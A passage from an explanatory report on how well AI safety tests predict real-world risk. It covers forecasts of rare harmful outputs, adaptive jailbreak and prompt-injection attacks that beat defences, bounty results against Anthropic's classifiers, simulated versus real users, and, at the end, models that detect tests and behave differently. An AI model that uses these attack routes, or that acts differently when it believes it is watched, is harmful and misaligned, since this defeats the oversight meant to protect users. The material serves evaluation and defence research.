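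With the minus sign, the formula would give 0.97 at 100 queries, but the value in the test was 0.0001. The sign is therefore almost certainly a misprint and not part of the formula Jones and colleagues used to get their results.

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, the developer would probably see no failures. But the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the bad behaviour in about one in 50 answers.

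### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues removed queries that already contained a key word from the answer. They then measured the probability that a target model would produce a specific sentence containing the answer. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had built them from.

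For each forecast, the researchers used a small set of queries as the test and a separate, larger set to stand in for deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

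A factor of ten is a lenient standard, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The absolute errors were small, averaging less than 0.02, because a model is very unlikely to produce any particular sentence.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the key word. In some cases, no test query had a probability above 0.5 of producing the key word, but at least one deployment query did. The forecasts correctly predicted that a deployment query would pass 0.5 in 75 per cent of those cases.

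Forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. In another experiment, the team could generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

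All these forecasts assume that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. The experiments ensured this by drawing both sets from one pool. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers build test sets from past usage or a small beta test. They acknowledge, however, that users find new uses for a model and that attackers may change their methods in response to it. The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, so the experiments do not show whether the straight line continues to billions of queries.

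### Better estimates and missing kinds of prompt

Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate elicitation probabilities. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to correct for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their method also counted any answer that the judge classified as harmful, instead of one fixed sentence. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) used a related method that changes the model's weights and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only on small models. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outside red teams seldom have.

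Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk. They randomly assigned 30 per cent of the rewritten StrongREJECT questions to the test set and 70 per cent to the deployment set, and the forecasts closely matched the results. This was an easy check on the forecasts, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set and contained rewrites of the same questions.

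Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues on toxic prompts that real users had written, taken from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set.

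Schwarzer and Niekum trace such forecasting errors to three causes. One is random variation in the highest test scores, which tends to make a ten-point fit forecast too high. Another is that the scores may not follow a straight line. The third is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

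Jones and colleagues may have seen fewer underestimates because one model wrote all their queries for a given substance from the same instructions, so a small test set was unlikely to miss a whole kind of query. The upward bias of a ten-point fit may also have reduced underestimates, but developers cannot rely on this by-product of the method as a safety margin.

If a model's scores on common prompts are little help in predicting its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting formula cannot make up for the rare prompts missing from a test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model itself so that a line fitted to its scores on a small test set would predict its highest scores on a larger one. In the experiment with optimised attacks, on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version of the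 training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The training requires scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of prompt included in the training.

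## Attackers who adapt after the test

A forecast based on a test depends on people sending the released system much the same requests as the testers did, but attackers deliberately try different ones. When a safeguard blocks a request, an adaptive attacker uses its response to choose the next one, and keeps changing method until something works.

Suppose a safeguard blocks all but one in 1,000 of the ways a person might phrase a harmful request. A fixed test of 100 random phrasings will find no failures about 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries phrasings at random has an even chance of getting through within about 700 tries, and one who learns from each refusal should need fewer. The attacker needs only one phrasing that works, because it can be reused or shared.

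Fixed tests become even easier to pass when developers build a safeguard from the same sort of attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure of several prompt injection defences to this. The defences check whether text resembles a known attack, so an attacker can evade them by keeping the same goal and changing the wording.

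### Measured gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent works through simulated emails, travel bookings, Slack messages or bank records, some of which contain an attacker's instructions. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent 11 per cent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. Their strongest attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they had not been designed for.

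AgentDojo scores an attack on a single attempt, so the rise came from better attacks rather than more attempts. CAISI measured the effect of repeated attempts separately. Across five attack goals, the average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt and 80 per cent with up to 25. If each attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the agent must have resisted some goals much more consistently than others. CAISI does not say how many hours the red teamers spent.

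In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the researchers achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. The table gives some of their results on about 80 AgentDojo scenarios, comparing a fixed attack with a search program that could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. Spotlighting labels text to help the model tell trusted material from untrusted, and PIGuard is a filter meant to detect injected instructions.

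| Model and added defence | Scenarios where the fixed attack succeeded | Scenarios where the search succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 | 76% |
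| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini had a perfect score against the fixed attack, but the search succeeded against it in three-quarters of the scenarios. Because the score was already perfect, the fixed test could not show whether adding a defence to GPT-5 Mini helped. Both defences in the table helped against the search, but PIGuard also stopped the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Some of the gap between the two attacks exists because the search had hundreds of tries. The median query counts suggest that it seldom needed most of them, though they leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded.

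Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the participants together succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The best of the three people who tried every scenario succeeded in 75 per cent. Most individual submissions failed. Only 1 to 2 per cent worked against GPT-5 protected by a defence called MELON, so a count of blocked attempts would make the protection look strong.

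The later study by He and colleagues found a smaller gap. They tested two small open-weight models with each of seven defences and with none. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These figures are hard to interpret because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable" subset of 40, so part of the difference may come from the choice of cases. A new defence that He and colleagues trained kept the success rate of each of their six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent. That is a good result against automated attacks, but in the competition people succeeded in scenarios where software had failed.

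Newer models have replaced all those named in these studies. About a year after the first CAISI tests, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* provided broader evidence from a public competition. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and they found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not uniformly safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A test built from attacks that worked on older, weaker models is therefore likely to make a stronger model look safer than it is.

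### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers withstood a long private red-teaming exercise, then failed in a public one. They are filters that block requests to a model, and answers from it, that fall into forbidden categories. Anthropic lists the categories in a written "constitution" and trains the filters on examples that language models write from it.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the private exercise in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the great majority of harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's web page about the same work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 183 active participants over two months. The researchers' best estimate of the total effort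 is 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

One participant seemed to have done so, but had found a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the mistake.

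The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic trained an improved version and tried it on a fixed set of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share that succeeded fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to 4.4 per cent with them.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company estimates that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day challenge would have missed the attacks that later succeeded. Four participants got past all eight on the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

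The private and public results conflict less than they seem to. If we apply the rule of three to hours instead of prompts, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with a true rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. At the public challenge's rate of one in 3,700 hours, the private exercise would have had about a 28 per cent chance of finding none. These calculations treat all hours as equal, which they aren't, and the two tests also used different questions and scoring.

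The public challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in production it could investigate suspicious accounts and update the classifiers. But real attackers have more than a week, and they have no reason to report what they find.

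*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic changed after further testing exposed weaknesses in a system that judged requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless until it is read alongside the request, so the new classifier reads the two together. In the final version, a check on the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, screens all conversations and passes about 5.5 per cent of them to a classifier that takes more.

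Anthropic ran bounties on four systems, each with eight questions. The table counts high-risk findings, which are attacks that got answers to at least six of the eight questions, with those answers scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| System | Model it guarded | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
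| Combined classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. At the rate for the oldest system, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 findings, and there would be one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The last row alone is therefore weak evidence that the final version is harder to break. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between exercises.

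Results for the two-stage version depended heavily on who was attacking. No participant in the bounty found a method that got answers to all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. They report no universal jailbreak for the final version, in which an estimated 1,736 hours of attack produced one high-risk finding. In a trial on production traffic, the final version would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests, whereas the improved 2025 classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 is no longer among Anthropic's newest models, so these results do not describe its current ones.

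### Does a theorem rule out robust guardrails?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, gives a mathematical reason why safeguards keep failing. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, says in the agency's announcement that his proof shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let Π be a policy, and let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks. A checker *C* takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement *T* such that

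*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

Some true statement has no proof that the checker can verify. In the manuscript version of the paper, that statement is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a prompt in Γ. This means that no program of *n* bits or fewer prints *x*.

Only finitely many programs are that short, and each prints at most one prompt. Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many prompts in Γ.

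Now suppose the checker could verify a proof that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print a particular prompt. We could write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs in order of length, stops at the first such proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt. Only the number *n* in this program varies, and writing it down takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program takes about 10,020 bits. It would then print a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a proof.

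This is a sound way to show that some facts about the length of programs are unprovable. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow. The unprovable fact about *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A filter has to determine whether *x* is a request it should refuse, and it can do that without knowing that length. The proof also takes *x* from Γ, the prompts that the policy blocks, so its examples do not evade the policy.

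A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample that confirms the gap. It is a finite set of guardrails with a single rule, and no prompt can evade it. Chaitin's result still holds, since the filter cannot prove how long the shortest program for a prompt is, but it can refuse the prompt without that proof. This filter is useless, but a slightly more useful one would accept only questions from an approved list and return answers that people had written and checked in advance.

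Vassilev gives a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Its proof has a further problem in one of its two cases, where short programs can print every forbidden prompt and the statement about *x* is therefore false. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker cannot prove the statement, but the theorem also requires the statement to be true.

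A theorem that supported the conclusion would have to account for usefulness. It might show that any filter that allows all harmless requests must also allow some harmful ones. Vassilev's argument does not include harmless requests that the system ought to answer, even though they make the problem hard. A student and a criminal can send the same words, so a developer who wants to help the student has to accept some risk.

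Some defences guarantee protection against certain attacks but make the system less useful. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of these defences, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Attacks on such an agent are certain to fail in most of the scenarios the researchers had selected, because nothing the agent reads can change the plan. But this works only for a limited set of tasks, since an agent that must read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan everything beforehand.

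The reasons to expect new attacks on general-purpose models are experience, the ambiguity of language and the number of possible prompts, which is far too large to test. Vassilev also gives the last two reasons, and they do not depend on the theorem. NIST's advice to keep looking for new attacks and updating the guardrails does not depend on it either.

### What it costs to break a safeguard

A safeguard can be worth having even if somebody can break it. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev sets the goal of making new exploits cost more to find than attackers can afford. On this view, the time, skill and money a red team needed to break a safeguard matter more than whether it succeeded.

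UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have failed both models and missed the improvement.

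If an expert's time costs £100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs £700, up from about £17. That may put off someone acting on impulse, but not an organised group with money. People can also share a method until the developer notices and blocks it, and £700 split among 1,000 users is 70 pence each.

Protection also varies by type of misuse and by model. Davies reports that UK AISI's experts took about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but 10 minutes to get other harmful content from it. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, Davies says. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's general capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains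 to companies' investment in safeguards, so developers cannot assume that a more capable model will be safer.

These times are not directly comparable with the hours in Anthropic's bounties. The person who found the one high-risk attack on the final classifiers took 30 hours, but all the participants together spent 1,736 hours. Someone looking for such an attack without knowing whether one existed should expect to spend closer to 1,736 hours, unless they were much more skilled than the average participant. UK AISI's experts broke every system they tried, so their times are a better guide to how long a highly skilled attacker would need.

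The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the safeguards against cyberattacks in GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long agent sessions. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version.

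For the next model, OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks on a much larger scale. Its automated search used over 700,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, according to the *GPT-5.6* system card (July 2026). UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the system card. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones. The testers had extensive information about the safeguards, which probably made them faster than outsiders would be. These results do not show how long it would take to jailbreak OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a major version ahead of GPT-5.6.

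OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and says it has placed barriers along the whole chain. A jailbreak that takes six hours would then be only part of an attacker's work. The attacker might also have to avoid detection for long enough to use the jailbreak, and then carry out the crime. UK AISI's times show that someone can get past the first barrier within a working day, but they don't include these later steps, so they may understate the effort needed to cause serious harm.

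## Simulated users compared with real users

Most people who use a released system are not attacking it, but they can still run into failures because they leave out a detail, misread an answer or lose patience. Tests made of single prompts will not expose these failures, so developers also test whole conversations, often with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person. A simulated user is inexpensive and can repeat a task hundreds of times, but the results apply to real use only if real people would have behaved in much the same way.

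### The parts of a simulated test

τ-bench, a public benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, is a typical example. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, both replaced its simulated customers with people.

In each test, a language model plays a customer by following written instructions. In one test, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clicky one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The instructions may add a persona, such as a detail-oriented customer who wants everything settled at once. The model writes the customer's messages, and the agent under test sees these messages but not the instructions. The agent has tools for reading and changing a mock database,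 and it must follow the shop's policies. At the end, a program checks that the database is in the one correct final state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

Any part of a simulation can make its results misleading. The test tasks may differ from those in live traffic. The persona can also affect the result. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to limit its pleasantries, the success rate on 18 tasks fell from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent, though a change that small could be chance. The model playing the customer can fail to stay in role, and some in the study by Zhou and colleagues introduced themselves as customer service agents. A mock database can lack the outages and duplicate accounts found in a real one.

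The automatic score may also differ from the customer's judgment. In the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected from people, participants rated 70.6 per cent of those that failed the automatic check as successful, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Participants could not inspect the final database, so they may sometimes have believed an agent that had not done what it promised. But an agent can also fail the check after solving the problem in a way the benchmark's designers had not expected.

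### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people for each task. The agent ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time. A developer relying on the simulator with the highest success rate would measure a failure rate of 22.2 per cent instead of 36.4 per cent, underestimating failures by about two-fifths. The agent did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people than it did with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

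The general-purpose models were easier for the agent to deal with than real users were. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.0 per cent for GPT-4o. They used a polite expression in 15.3 per cent of messages, compared with 49.0 per cent for GPT-4o. When the agent asked one participant for a name and ZIP code, the participant replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and moved on to another request.

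To summarise such differences, Zhou and colleagues devised an index of faithfulness from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four cover behaviour: style, how customers give information, how they handle uncertainty and how they react to errors. If a simulator shows some behaviour at rate *M* and people show it at rate *H*, its score for that behaviour is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

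GPT-4o therefore scores about 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares how the two groups rate the agent. Different groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models did not reliably imitate people more faithfully.

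A simulated user with a low index can still produce success rates close to those of real users, because the index counts style as much as outcomes. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, against 87.4 for people, but its success rates at each level of difficulty differed from people's by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a better index than GPT-4o but a larger average error, 17.2 points. Anyone using simulated users to estimate success rates should therefore check this error separately from the index.

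Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the conversations that people had held with the agent, and its ratings were a poor substitute for the participants' own. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than theirs. A developer who relied on the model's ratings would miss much of the participants' irritation.

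Prompting the simulator to be more difficult did not solve the problem. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent for real users. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for real users, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

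The human results are also an imperfect standard. Participants were playing a role and had no money or travel plans at stake. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which a participant had not played the role well enough. Real customers can be careless or confused too, so the screening may have made people look more like simulators than they are.

### Errors in both directions

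Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model simulating the customer, keeping GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake that difference of almost nine points for an improvement in the agent. Part of the difference may exist because the newer simulator had been trained on the public benchmark.

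They then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who each attempted four tasks from a set of 18. The researchers had chosen the set by running each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picking three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50 per cent by design.

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. This is close to its overall rate with simulated users, but only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Across the six levels, the simulated and human rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it had completed in three simulated runs out of five.

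Task selection may explain part of the surprising result on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 31 per cent has about a 16 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks may have ended up in the hardest group by bad luck. Luck is less likely to explain the drop from 60 to 39 per cent, because that group started below GPT-4o's average of 67.8 per cent across all the retail tasks, and chance selection would tend to make its rate rise on retesting.

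The simulator was also more accurate for some groups of users than for others. Among US participants, its average error was 11.7 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. This difference in success rates remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited outside the United States, success rates did not differ significantly between countries.

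Even when success rates were similar, the causes of failure differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the simulated failures but only 24.5 per cent of the human ones. The customer alone was responsible for 40.0 per cent of the simulated failures and 62.2 per cent of the human ones, typically after a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. A team working from the simulated failures would correct the agent's mistakes but might never train it to notice when a customer is confused. Zhao and colleagues warned of the same problem in driving simulators, where a correct failure rate can hide unrealistic failures.

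Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and that changing the prompt has mixed effects, but they differ on the direction of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better overall, while Seshadri and colleagues found overestimates on some tasks and underestimates on others. Both findings can be true because a customer who is easier on average can still be harder on particular tasks. The agents' success rates with human users, 63.6 and 45.2 per cent, are not comparable because Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent and a small set of tasks spread evenly across difficulty levels. They also compared people with only one simulator. Together, the results mean that a developer cannot correct a simulated success rate by subtracting a fixed amount.

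### Simulated patients and medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. Participants had to choose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

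The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The control group mostly used search engines or trusted websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
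|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of their conversations with people, partly because people did not tell them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from the conditions the models offered, which averaged 2.21 per conversation and were correct about a third of the time. The models could also be inconsistent.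 Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated patients were poor predictors of these results. When the simulated patients did ten percentage points better on one scenario than another, people did only about two to three points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course or all ten chose a wrong one. Running hundreds more simulated patients would add little information about how differently people behave.

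Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, so the percentages do not describe today's models. A newer model might ask better questions, but higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence of that. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on exam questions about a condition, while people using it scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario. The participants were also describing imagined symptoms from a scenario, and fear or pain might change what someone tells a chatbot.

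Testers who replay recorded conversations do not have to invent the user's messages, but the recorded user cannot react to the model's new answers. When a simulated user behaves unnaturally, it can help the model recognise that it is being tested.

### The same applications under attack and in ordinary use

All three studies measured how well ordinary people completed tasks set by researchers. None included attackers, and a failure in the shopping and travel tasks was usually something like a wrong order. The studies therefore do not show whether simulated attackers behave like real ones, or how often severe harms occur in use.

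NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) tests the same applications through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming, and field testing with ordinary users (NIST, *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan*, 2024). Field testing is meant to show, among other things, "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does good or harm. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

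The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious risks. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, as a stand-in for protecting private or dangerous information. Another planned meals around a user's dietary needs, and a third planned journeys without inventing facts. The red teamers tried to make the applications break these rules, while the field testers used the applications to find information or make plans. NIST (2025) also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application could not earn a good score by refusing everything.

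*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) analysed three of the applications, using results from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. The overall scores below combine experts' judgements with testers' questionnaire answers. The rule-breaking scores come from the experts alone. All scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse.

| Application | Score | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
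|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | Overall | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| | Rule-breaking | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | Overall | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| | Rule-breaking | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | Overall | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |
| | Rule-breaking | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored worse on rule-breaking with red teamers than with field testers. The gap was small for the travel planner, which suggests that ordinary questions could lead it to state falsehoods or withhold information almost as readily as deliberate attacks could. The television guide's overall score was worst in field testing, even though its rule-breaking score was best there. The typical field tester reported no spoilers but gave the guide only middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. A red team looking for spoilers could easily overlook that kind of failure.

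The meal planner did worst on the scripted prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed mistakes that the experts noticed, that the application may have handled scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not have resembled real use. The pilot cannot show which explanation is right. Its samples were small, and they warn against ranking models by their scores because the scores do not account for measurement uncertainty.

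Before NIST calibrated the judgements, expert annotators were asked in 741 cases whether an application had broken a rule, and they could not decide in 111 of them. The field tests took place in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions", with assigned tasks, so they were closer to ordinary use than red teaming but did not test the applications in production. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

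## Models that can tell a test from real use

An artificial test can also give misleading results if the model detects that it is a test and behaves differently. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, or for its statements that it is.

The bias depends on how often the model recognises tests and on how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *b*ₜ when it treats a situation as a test and *b*ᵣ when it treats it as real. It treats a share *s* of test cases as tests, and wrongly treats a share *u* of real cases as tests. If the cases are otherwise alike,

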